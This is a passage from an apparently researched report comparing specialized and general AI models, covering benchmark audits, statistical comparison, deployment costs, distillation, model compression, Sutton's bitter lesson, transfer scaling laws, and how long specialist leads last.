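Some fields lack even a common test. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI systems for penetration testing, in which experts look for a computer system's weaknesses by attacking it with permission. They concluded that gains from specialized systems are hard to compare across different kinds of task because the evaluations use different benchmarks. One system in the survey succeeded on 74.2% of a set of 67 targets and another on 72.7% of a different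 set, so the two figures can't show which system is better.

### Faulty and saturated tests

A test can be flawed even when both sides take it under equal conditions. To prevent this, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems in 2024 and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether models could fairly solve the remaining problems. It then recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too.

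| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public part |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 |
| Chosen for close review | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 flagged by an automatic filter |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per problem | Five engineers per problem, and separately AI agents with a researcher |
| Broken | 59.4% of those reviewed | 249 according to the engineers, 200 according to the agents and researcher |
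| Share of the whole test | At least 16% | 27% to 34% |

The most common flaw in SWE-bench Verified was tests that accepted only one particular solution. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct program with a different function name failed. A model that had memorized the original fix could pass, so faulty tests can favor models that saw the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If none of the flawed problems could be solved without memorizing the fix, the highest fair score would be about 84%, barely above the top score at the time.

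OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro are broken and retracts the earlier recommendation. The engineers judged each problem they reviewed for themselves before seeing the automatic analysis, which reduced the risk that they would simply agree with it. They did not review the 445 problems that the filter passed, so some of those may be broken too.

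*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also includes problems with overly lenient tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from project histories.

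Lenient tests can hide large differences in quality. In the Northwestern study, the newest Claude model stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the software maintainers' tests for the fix in only 61%.

A saturated test also hides differences between systems. The leading systems on MedQA miss almost no questions, so a specialist that ties with a general model there may still be far behind on harder cases. If experts examine the questions the leading systems miss and find that many are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the answer key, the test can no longer rank those systems.

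### Leads that could be luck

Suppose a general model and a specialist answer the same 500 questions. Both are right on 400 and both are wrong on 35. Only the general model is right on 45, and only the specialist is right on 20, so the general model scores 89% and the specialist 84%.

McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two systems on shared questions, uses only the 65 questions that one side won. If the systems were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would average 0 with a standard deviation of √65. Writing b and c for the two counts,

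z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (45 − 20) / √65 ≈ 3.1.

If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would appear in only about one in 500 comparisons. Researchers can therefore conclude that the general model is better on questions like these, probably by two to eight points.

If the counts were 30 and 27, z would be 3 / √57, or about 0.4. Equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large about 69% of the time, so researchers could not tell which was better. They also could not conclude that the systems were equal, because the data would be consistent with anything from a 3.6-point lead for the general model to a 2.4-point lead for the specialist. A developer could not use this result to show that its system matched a frontier model.

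Even a z of 3.1 supports a conclusion only about the two systems as tested. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) shows that a statistically significant win by one method's best model does not establish that the method is better, because retraining could reverse the order. Contamination or careless prompting can also produce a high z.

### A minimum design for a fair comparison

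A fair comparison needs at least the following:

1. **The same base model, where possible.** Researchers fine-tune a general model and its specialized version on the same examples, which isolates the effect of specialization. A buyer also needs a comparison with the best current general model, but that one can't show why the winner won.
2. **Equal tuning effort.** Each side gets the same working hours, computing budget and practice questions. Nobody tunes on the test itself, a common fault according to *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026).
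3. **Fresh questions.** People with no stake in the result write or collect them after both systems' training data end, and experts remove any that are broken before the test begins.
4. **Blinded experts.** Specialists in the subject rate the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and all answers have the same formatting. At least two experts rate each answer, so that readers can see how far they agree.
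5. **Reported cost and versions.** The report gives the exact model versions, test dates, prompts, tools and reasoning settings, along with the cost and time per answer. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for most of this.
6. **Open records.** The researchers publish the number of questions that each side alone got right, so that anyone can run McNemar's test. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" and asks for the results of audits and leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on the cleaner questions.

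## Cost, latency and control

A company may keep a specialized model even after a fair test shows that a general model gives better answers. The specialized model may be cheap enough to make up for a few extra errors, or fast enough for a job that needs quick answers. Privacy rules or regulators may also prevent the company from using the general model. Cost was already a large part of the case for MedGemma and for coding models such as Composer 2.5.

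### The break-even volume

A specialized model costs money before it answers anything, because someone has to pay for labels, engineers and training. If F is that initial cost, and c_g and c_s are the costs per query of the general and the specialized model, the specialist has paid for itself after

N = F / (c_g − c_s)

queries. Suppose a specialist costs $50,000 to build and $0.0005 per query to run, while a general model costs $0.01 per query. The break-even volume is 50,000 / 0.0095, or about 5.3 million queries. A hospital network with 5 million patient messages a year would get there in a little over a year. If the general model's price falls to $0.001, the break-even volume rises to 100 million queries, or 20 years of messages. The specialist would be obsolete long before then.

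This formula assumes that both models are equally accurate. If the specialist makes extra errors on a share d of queries, and each error costs k, the formula becomes

N = F / (c_g − c_s − dk).

If the specialist makes five extra errors per thousand queries and each error costs $1, the break-even volume rises to 11.1 million queries at the original price of $0.01 per query. With ten extra errors, the specialist never breaks even because the errors cost more than it saves. A less accurate specialist can therefore make sense for sorting customer mail, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but rarely where a mistake is expensive.

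### Falling prices and longer answers

Valdes Gonzalez found that, at January 2026 prices, sorting a million news stories by topic cost at most about $10 with a fine-tuned BERT-family model and $276 with zero-shot GPT-4o. If the fine-tuned model cost $50,000 to build, it would break even with GPT-4o after about 190 million stories.

Cheaper general models have since appeared. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested *typed decision models* in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*. These models take a text and a question with fixed answers, and return a probability for each answer without being trained on the task. One of them, Jev, cost a median of $50 per million items, which would raise the break-even volume above a billion. The texts differ from those in the January test, so comparing the two prices gives only a rough idea of how far costs have fallen.

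The cost of a task can also rise while the price of a token falls, because newer models often do more work before they answer. In January, using GPT-4o to judge an average film review of 333 tokens cost $0.00084 with a one-token answer. If it had first written 1,000 tokens of reasoning, at $10 per million output tokens, the same review would have cost about 13 times as much. The price per token would have had to fall by more than 90% to offset that increase. Longer prompts also raise the cost of a task. Adding worked examples raised GPT-4o's cost on film reviews by 82% and its score by only 0.05 points.

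Delay matters separately from price. On news stories, the small models typically answered in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0 to 1.4 seconds. The slowest 1% of Claude's answers took more than 4.5 seconds, compared with about half a second for the small models. On the longer film reviews, however, GPT-4o was faster than the small model RoBERTa, typically taking 0.34 seconds compared with 0.62, because RoBERTa ran on two ordinary processor cores instead of an AI chip.

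### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

In 2024, the small models were also clearly more accurate. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, Bucher and Martini (2024) compared several fine-tuned models with zero-shot GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The table shows the accuracy of the fine-tuned DeBERTa (435 million weights) and the two general models. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

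| Task | DeBERTa | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of economic news | 92% | 87% | 86% | 73% |
| Support for a Supreme Court nominee in tweets | 94% | 58% | 61% | 50% |
| Anger in German political texts | 88% | 20% | 15% | 71% |
| Nationalist parties' positions on the EU | 92% | 38% | 26% | 83% |

The gains from fine-tuning leveled off after only about 200 to 500 labeled examples. A faulty prompt or a mistake in reading the output may explain the anger scores better than an inability to recognize anger, because a model that is right 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question would be right 85% of the time with its answers reversed.

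A small model also did better in a study of hospital triage, but against weak baselines. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 4,814 labeled patient inquiries from a Chinese hospital to train and test MacBERT, a relative of BERT with about 100 million weights. The model sorted the inquiries into eight purposes, such as renewing a prescription. It reached an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for a medical language model and 0.59 for the general Qwen2.5-7B, both zero-shot. It took 6.2 milliseconds per inquiry on a consumer graphics card. On 497 inquiries from a nationwide website, its score fell to 0.58, while the other two models both fell to 0.39.

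Neither model compared with MacBERT had more than 7 billion weights or any training on the task, so the study is better evidence for the value of labeled training data than for the value of small models. MacBERT recognized 169 of 180 prescription renewal requests but did badly on requests for a particular doctor, which were rare in the data, so a hospital could automate the renewals and leave the other inquiries to staff.

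Šuppa and Kopčan's test is much broader and includes current general models. They took published papers from 2024 to 2026, replaced each paper's model with Jev, and kept the paper's test data and scoring. With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the original model on 12 of 46 test sets. Where the original model had been trained on the paper's own labels, Jev matched or beat it on only 4 of 38. Three rival decision models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, mostly succeeded and failed on the same test sets as Jev.

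Jev's most common problem was that annotators had followed rules that aren't clear from the label names. In one dataset, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev read the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Models learn such rules from labeled examples without anyone writing them down. However, stating the rules raised scores by only 2.5 points on average, so unstated rules are probably only part of the explanation.

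Šuppa and Kopčan then allowed 500 training labels on a smaller group of tasks and measured how much of the gap between Jev and the original models each method closed. Small fine-tuned models closed a median of 59%. Automatically rewriting Jev's questions and calibrating its answers closed 72%, at a median cost of $1.66 per search. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, closed 97%.

In these results, F falls as well as c_g. If 500 labels and a little engineering cost $2,000 instead of $50,000, a specialist that saves $0.0005 per query breaks even after 4 million queries instead of 100 million. But the most accurate specialist in this test was a general model with 27 billion weights, which costs far more to run than a BERT-sized model.

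A small model can also get a high score by relying on keywords. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) tested models on Reddit posts labeled by the forum they came from. A zero-shot frontier model had the highest F1, at 0.846, and a fine-tuned model with 110 million weights scored 0.831. But 69.3% of the posts from the anxiety forum contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When Huynh and Pham deleted the names of conditions, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion weights lost 25.4 points, while the one frontier model they retested lost 8.6. A service looking for people who have not yet named their condition might do better with the general model despite its price.

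The age of the small model matters too. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) reports an F1 of 77.3 for GPT-5.2 and 57.7 for BERT on one set of arguments, but the BERT result dates from 2018.

Companies can also use both kinds of model. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa sorts survey responses and passes a response to GPT-3.5 only when its own confidence is below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any pair. If the small model passes on a share r of queries, the average cost is

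c = c_s + r c_g.

With the first set of prices above and r = 4%, the cost is $0.0009 per query, less than a tenth of the general model's price. The savings are worthwhile only if the small model's confidence tends to be low when its answer is wrong.

### Distillation

A general model can also supply the training data for its own cheaper replacement. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA, outlines how a company could do this:

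1. Record the prompts that the general model, called the teacher, receives and the answers it gives. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough.
2. Remove personal and confidential data.
3. Group the prompts into recurring tasks, such as extracting dates from invoices.
4. Choose a small model, called the student, for each task.
5. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's answers.
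6. Repeat the process as the company's needs change.

In the fifth step, the student can copy either the teacher's final answers or its probabilities. With probabilities, training reduces the loss

L = −Σₖ t(k) log s(k),

where t(k) and s(k) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer k. Suppose the teacher gives a patient's message a 70% chance of being a prescription renewal, 25% of being a follow-up question and 5% of being something else. The label "renewal" alone would hide the resemblance to a follow-up question, so the probabilities teach the student more from the same message.

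A distilled specialist depends on the general model that served as its teacher. It learns the teacher's mistakes along with its skills, unless human labels or automatic checks correct them. When a better teacher appears, the owner has to collect new answers and train again. Even if the specialist replaces a frontier model for individual queries in daily use, its usefulness still comes from the general model's abilities.

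### Compressing a translation model

Shrinking the general model can also cut costs. In *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026) ran compressed translation models from 13 teams on the same kind of chip. In the main track, every team started from Google's Gemma 3 12B. A second track allowed any model with fewer than 20 billion weights.

The most successful method was *quantization*, which stores each weight less precisely. At 16 bits each, 12 billion weights take up about 22 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), and at 4 bits, less than 6 GiB. Other teams used *pruning*, which removes parts of the network, or approximated its large matrices with simpler ones. The table shows estimated quality for Czech to German and speed averaged over the languages each system handled.

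| System | Method | Size (GiB) | Characters per second | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Uncompressed | 22.7 | 735 | 56.3 |
| TahomaMT | 8-bit weights | 10.7 | 5,591 | 56.2 |
| arc/ilsp | 4-bit weights, smaller vocabulary | 6.6 | 3,543 | 56.1 |
| Vicomtech | Heavy pruning, retraining, 4-bit weights | 3.6 | 6,477 | 44.3 |
| TMU-onono | Matrices approximated with binary ones | 2.3 | 445 | 27.9 |
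| Pare4Bit | Newer Gemma 4 12B, 4-bit weights | 9.6 | 1,070 | 58.7 |
| Tilde | Distilled 8B translation model, 4-bit weights | 5.3 | 2,228 | 58.0 |

Quantization cut Gemma's size by more than two-thirds with almost no loss in estimated quality, but the most aggressive methods ruined the translations. Speed depended heavily on the software that ran the model. One 8-bit version of Gemma ran at about half the speed of the original because its software handled the smaller weights inefficiently.

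The last two rows compare a general model with a specialist. Tilde started from a model with 15 billion weights, distilled from one with 30 billion, that it had adapted to Czech and German translation. It then distilled this model further to 8 billion weights. Pare4Bit chose a newer general model that was already available in 4-bit form. The general model scored slightly higher, but the specialist was about half the size and twice as fast.

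The quality scores come from metrics that don't use a reference translation. Metrics of this kind matched human rankings relatively poorly in the main WMT26 contest. On Egyptian Arabic, one pruned version of Gemma scored nine points above the original on the metric used in the table, while a second metric scored it slightly below the original. The collapses in quality are too large to be measurement error, but a difference of a point or less means little.

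### Small models in agents

An AI agent calls a language model many times to finish one job, so the price of each call matters more than it does in a chat. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that small models, roughly those under 10 billion weights, should handle most of these calls. Many calls are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form for another program, and use only a fraction of a general model's abilities. They often require one strict format, which a model can learn through fine-tuning. According to the paper, a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. An agent could still call a large model for conversation or difficult reasoning.

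The paper also answers several objections. One is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can make the small model reliable enough, and that agents break hard problems into simple steps. But something has to divide the problem correctly, and small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If an agent makes 20 calls and any failure ruins the job, calls that succeed 99% of the time give

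0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%,

while calls that succeed 97% of the time give only 54%. The case for small models is therefore strongest where software can check each step and retry it.

Another objection is that large providers can keep their chips busy, while a company's own server for a specialized model may sit idle. Suppose a server costs $2 an hour and can handle 100,000 queries an hour. At full load, each query costs $0.00002. At 1,000 queries an hour, each costs $0.002, which is twice the lower general-model price in the break-even example. The company also has to pay people to maintain the server. Belcak and colleagues accept that this objection is valid and that the answer varies from case to case. They also accept that the industry's heavy investment in large models could keep those models dominant even if small ones would be good enough.

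### Data, versions and approval

Some organizations cannot send their data to an outside provider. A tool that searches a company's files for confidential material, for instance, would defeat its purpose if it sent every file to another company. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a classifier that runs on the user's computer. On 1,000 texts, it chose the right category 95.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 76.9% for GPT-5. Its accuracy was only 48.2% on detailed subcategories, though still well ahead of both general models. The developer created the benchmark, and newer general models may do better.

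An organization that must keep its data on site can still use a general model instead of a specialized one. It can run an openly available model, such as Qwen3.8-27B, on its own machines if it can afford the hardware. Some organizations can also arrange private access to a closed model, as NYU Langone did with its internal version of GPT. This requirement mainly rules out frontier models available only through a provider's servers, and the cost of local hardware favors smaller models.

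A provider can also withdraw a model that its customers rely on. In March 2023, OpenAI told users that it would shut down its Codex models in about three days, then kept the models available to researchers after complaints. A replacement may be better on average but still treat some cases differently, so a bank or hospital has to test its whole system again. Valdes Gonzalez points out that a team with its own model can store the exact weights and settings, reproduce an old decision during an audit, and return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. Any model with downloadable weights, whether general or specialized, offers the same control.

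Regulatory approval favors specialized systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a medical device for a stated use, such as flagging possible strokes on brain scans, and the manufacturer has to provide evidence for that use. By mid-2025, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most for medical imaging. A general model has no single use to test, and good results on one task are weak evidence that it is safe on another. A manufacturer can build a device with a fixed purpose around a general model, but a significant change to the model may require a new authorization unless the FDA has approved a plan for such changes in advance. The manufacturer would therefore need the model's provider to keep the authorized version running for as long as hospitals use the device.

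## The bitter lesson and its limits

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, makes a narrower claim than people usually take from it. Many people expect general models to make specialized systems obsolete in nearly every field, and they often cite the essay as support.

### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 2.8 times as much computation after a three-year project, 32 times as much after ten years, and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A method that can use the extra computation will eventually overtake one that depends on built-in knowledge. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, so building in what they know about the field seems the obvious way to improve a system.

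Sutton supports this with four examples. In chess, researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, where programs also learned through self-play. In speech recognition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, deep networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

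In each case, built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied its designers, but progress then leveled off. The breakthrough came from search or learning, the two methods that Sutton thinks can use almost any amount of computation.

Sutton writes that massively more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, but he gives no way to predict when general methods will overtake specialized ones in a particular field. A company that needs a product for the next three years could accept his whole argument and still build in expert knowledge. This vague timing also makes the argument hard to refute, because a hand-built system that is still ahead may not have been overtaken yet. Since Sutton picked fields where search and learning had already won, his examples can't show how often they fail to win.

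### General methods and general models

People often conflate a claim about methods with a claim about models. The first is that learning and search beat hand-built knowledge, and the second is that general models beat specialized ones. A system can fit one claim but not the other, as when a specialized model that learns from data outperforms a general one.

| | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
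| **Mostly hand-built** | Early chess programs | Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge as logical rules |
| **Mostly learned** | AlphaZero | Frontier language models |

Sutton argued for the claim about methods, and the winning systems in all four of his histories were narrow. AlphaZero is good evidence for his argument, but it doesn't show that general models beat specialized systems. OpenAI's o3 beat o1-ioi without the hand-built selection strategy that o1-ioi used. That result also mainly supports the claim about methods, because both systems came from general reasoning models.

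The claim about models also requires that training on other things help with the task at hand. Researchers can measure how much it helps.

### What pretraining is worth in task data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some language models on Python code from scratch and others first on English text and then on Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They call this amount the *effective data transferred*, D_T, and found that it roughly followed

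D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode tokens and their positions. For pretraining on text, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. With 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python,

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters.

Pretraining was therefore worth about 475 times the Python that the model had received. The measured figure for this case was closer to 1,000 times, so the formula is only a rough guide. The table repeats the calculation for more Python and for models pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages (k = 210,000, α = 0.096). The multiplier is (D_F + D_T) / D_F, the total effective data divided by the real data.

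| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | D_T, text pretraining | Multiplier, text | Multiplier, text and other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 476 | 1,820 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 73 | 228 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 12 | 29 |

The amount transferred (D_T) grows with the task data (D_F), but much more slowly, so the relative benefit falls. With text pretraining, ten times as much Python data cuts the ratio of D_T to D_F by a factor of 6.6. A specialist is therefore at a severe disadvantage against a pretrained model when task data are scarce, but not when they are plentiful.

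Model size has the opposite effect, since a model with ten times as many weights transfers 2.4 times as much. When Hernandez and colleagues held the amount of Python fixed and enlarged the models, those trained from scratch eventually stopped improving, while the pretrained ones continued to improve. So if the task data are fixed, more computation helps a broadly trained model but soon stops helping a specialist trained from scratch. If computation can produce more task data, the specialist benefits too, as AlphaZero did from playing 140 million games of Go against itself.

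With enough task data, pretraining can even hurt. Models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained, once the training data exceeded about 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, because the pretrained weights seem unable to adapt fully. They did not try hard to fix the problem by tuning, and larger models may not have it.

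The formula holds only when task data are scarce, which the paper defines as at most a tenth of the data a model would need to get within 1% of its best possible loss. It also comes from a single target, Python, and describes next-token loss, which may not reflect how well a model does a job.

### What later work corrects

The 2021 experiments did not vary the amount of pretraining, so they could not show whether enough of it would make task data unnecessary. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, examined this by fine-tuning 15 checkpoints of one 2.8-billion-weight model on five kinds of data. He fitted the formula

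L = (A · p^−a + G) · f^−b + E,

where L is the loss, p the amount of pretraining, f the amount of task data, and E the loss that no model can avoid. A, a and b are fitted constants. As p grows without limit, the first term disappears but G remains. Barnett calls G the *transfer gap*, and only more task data can reduce its effect.

The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented world. A model cannot learn invented facts from the web, or the facts in a company's private files. Extra task data also reduced the loss slowly. The fitted value of b for the biographies was 0.123, so halving the loss that remains after unlimited pretraining would take 2^(1/0.123), or about 280, times as much task data.

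But a small gap doesn't always mean good transfer. The genome of a house cat had a gap of only 0.55, smaller than a statistics textbook's, and Barnett suggests that the model could find little structure in the genome to learn. His fine-tuning sets were tiny, so the exact values may not hold for larger ones.

Studies in other fields mostly find the same decline in relative benefit:

- *Tab2Visual* (2025) draws tables as images and classifies them with a vision network. Pretraining on ordinary photographs raised the average AUC by 7.5% on small datasets and by about 1% on larger ones.
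- *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the 2021 formula to heart signals. Pretraining saved data on all six tasks, and saved most on those closest to the pretraining task.
- *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) tested two physics models on simulated materials. One gained from pretraining, most of all with little data. On one dataset, the other did better when trained from scratch.

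The last result is an important exception because it shows that pretraining on the wrong material can fail to help even when data are limited. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that some of the advantage from pretraining in its language-model experiments shrank when the models trained longer on the target data. A comparison that stops training early can therefore exaggerate the benefit of pretraining.

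### A theorem in favor of general models

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect general models to overtake specialized ones. Its main idea is that a model performs worse for every useful distinction it fails to make.

Suppose a model reads notes about patients with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, in equal numbers. At a certain point in the note, the next word is "insulin" for 90% of type 1 patients and 30% of type 2 patients. A model that treats the two groups alike can at best predict 60% for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.673. A model that separates them gets 0.468. The difference, 0.205, is the *excess loss*. It is zero only if the model separates all the groups that can be told apart in its training text.

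A general model with zero excess loss on a mixture of many tasks has kept every distinction that any of those tasks requires, so it matches or beats every specialist on each one. The theorem does not imply that it will do better than the specialists, since a perfect specialist would tie with it.

The assumption of a perfect fit matters because a model with limited capacity has to drop some distinctions. To analyze which ones go first, Dalla Riva adds a penalty for complexity, so that the model keeps a distinction only if its average benefit over all the training text exceeds the penalty. Suppose the penalty for separating the two kinds of diabetes is 0.007. A specialist that needs the distinction in every passage gains 0.205 and keeps it. A general model that needs it in one passage out of 1,000 gains only 0.0002 on average and drops it. When capacity is limited, the same theory therefore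 favors specialists on distinctions that are rare in general text.

The penalty is a simplified stand-in for what happens in real training, and Dalla Riva tested the theory only on very small transformers. The theorem also covers only tasks in the training mixture, which excludes private records. A model that has kept every distinction may still fail to use one when it answers.

### Brooks on human design

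The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). Kat Bailey's *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) summarizes Brooks's argument that search and learning succeeded only because people made ingenious choices about design and architecture, so none of Sutton's examples is purely search or learning.

Sutton's own account of vision gives Brooks some support. Sutton acknowledges that modern networks still build in convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. Engineers chose convolution because they knew something about images, and it saves a network from having to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner of a picture.

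Sutton could answer that he objects to building in the contents of knowledge but explicitly allows methods for finding it. Convolution works for pictures of anything, while a rule about one phoneme helps only with that phoneme. In time-series forecasting, a plain transformer did about as well as more elaborate designs, which also supports his view. But much of the human effort has moved into data and tests instead of disappearing. OpenAI used handmade rules to filter Whisper's training transcripts, and experts wrote the tasks and tests that Surge AI used to train a coding model. For a company with expertise in one field, this suggests putting that expertise into data and tests, which it can reuse with the next model.

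### Sutton on language models

Sutton doubts that frontier language models bear out his argument, even though they seem to because they use enormous amounts of computation. In his essay he calls for agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered," but language models learn mostly from what people have already written.

Sutton developed this objection with David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that good human data is running out in important fields, and that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know. They want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurable effects, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant, not only from people's opinions of an answer.

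In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation but said that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of his lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

This objection applies less to reasoning models, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a form of learning from experience. But this training works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, which makes human text hard to do without. AlphaZero could start from random weights because even random play sometimes wins, whereas random typing almost never produces a working program. Sutton expects human text to eventually hold these models back, but this remains an open question.

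Even if he is right, general models would benefit only if experience in one field also helped in others. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, practice in mathematics and programming did not carry over to law or medicine.

### Three cases

Translation fits the account well. If broad training matters most when task data are scarce, general models should lead most in language pairs with few translated sentences. In Zong and colleagues' small comparison, Gemma clearly led only on the two pairs with the least data.

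Drug property prediction goes against the bitter lesson, at least for the small pretrained models that Guo and Ding tested. Classical models, mostly using hand-designed lists of molecular fragments, did best more often than language models that learned their features by pretraining on SMILES strings. Pretraining should have been a large advantage, because the datasets averaged only about 6,400 records per property.

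A large transfer gap could explain this, since strings of symbols describe the structure of molecules and contain no measurements of toxicity. But anyone can blame a failure on the transfer gap afterward. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers first estimated the gap from small experiments and then predicted which method would win.

Tables are a harder case to classify. Models such as TabPFN overtook boosted trees by using computation to train on millions of synthetic tables, as Sutton would expect. But people designed the programs that generate those tables, and much of TabAbax's improvement came from designing them better, which fits Brooks's view. Table models are also weakest on very large tables, where a method trained on one table alone has plenty of data. This is consistent with the transfer formula.

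## How long specialist leads last, and what this means for narrow AI

The transfer formula suggests which specialist systems should keep their lead over general models longest, but estimating that lead in months or years requires dated cases. The length of the lead matters to companies deciding whether to build a specialist, and to people who want society to rely on narrow systems because they think more general ones are too dangerous.

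### Ten dated cases

A lag on a named test starts when a specialist's developers publish its score. It ends when the first general model that can match that score becomes available or when someone publishes the model's matching score, whichever comes first. If the model needs a special method to match the score, such as Medprompt, that method must also be public. Calling the specialist as a tool doesn't count, because any chatbot that can run Stockfish would then match Stockfish.

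Some specialized systems were still ahead in the last published comparison. We can measure their leads only up to that date, because a test from July 2025 can't show whether a model from 2026 would have closed the gap.

| Specialist | Test | Specialist's score published | First general model known to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | Linked questions about earnings reports | March 30, 2023 | GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | −0.5 |
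| BioMedLM | MedQA | December 2022 | Flan-PaLM, December 2022 | 0 |
| o1-ioi | 2024 IOI problems, 50 submissions each | September 2024 | o3, February 2025 | 5 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | MedQA | May 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt, November 2023 | 6 |
| Harvey's legal system | BigLaw Bench | August 2024 | Seven general models, May 2025 | At most 9 |
| Codex | HumanEval | July 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 | At most 20 |
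| AlphaCode | Codeforces rating | February 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 31 |
| SAM | Outlining the object at a point | April 2023 | None by July 2025 | Over 27 |
| NYUTron | Five predictions from hospital notes | June 2023 | None by November 2025 | Over 29 |
| AlphaZero | Chess at engine strength | December 2017 | None by April 2026 | Over 100 |

BloombergGPT never had a lead over GPT-4, which had been available for 16 days when Bloomberg announced its model. BioMedLM, a medical model with 2.7 billion weights, was overtaken on MedQA 11 days after its announcement, when Google published a score for Flan-PaLM that was 17 points higher. *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) still cites BioMedLM as evidence that small specialists can outperform much larger general models.

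Some of the other entries are approximate. An earlier general model may have matched Codex or Harvey's system without anyone publishing the score. AlphaCode and o1-preview competed in different Codeforces contests. NYUTron's developers tested it on older notes than researchers later used to test general models. Still, DeepSeek R1 averaged 72.5% on the later notes, below NYUTron's lowest score on the five predictions.

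### The median, and why memory shortens it

The median of the seven finished lags is 6 months. With the three unfinished leads included, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth of ten values, or

(9 + 20) / 2 = 14.5 months.

This calculation works even though some leads have not ended, because each of those has already lasted longer than 20 months. The true median could be somewhat lower, since both middle values are upper limits.

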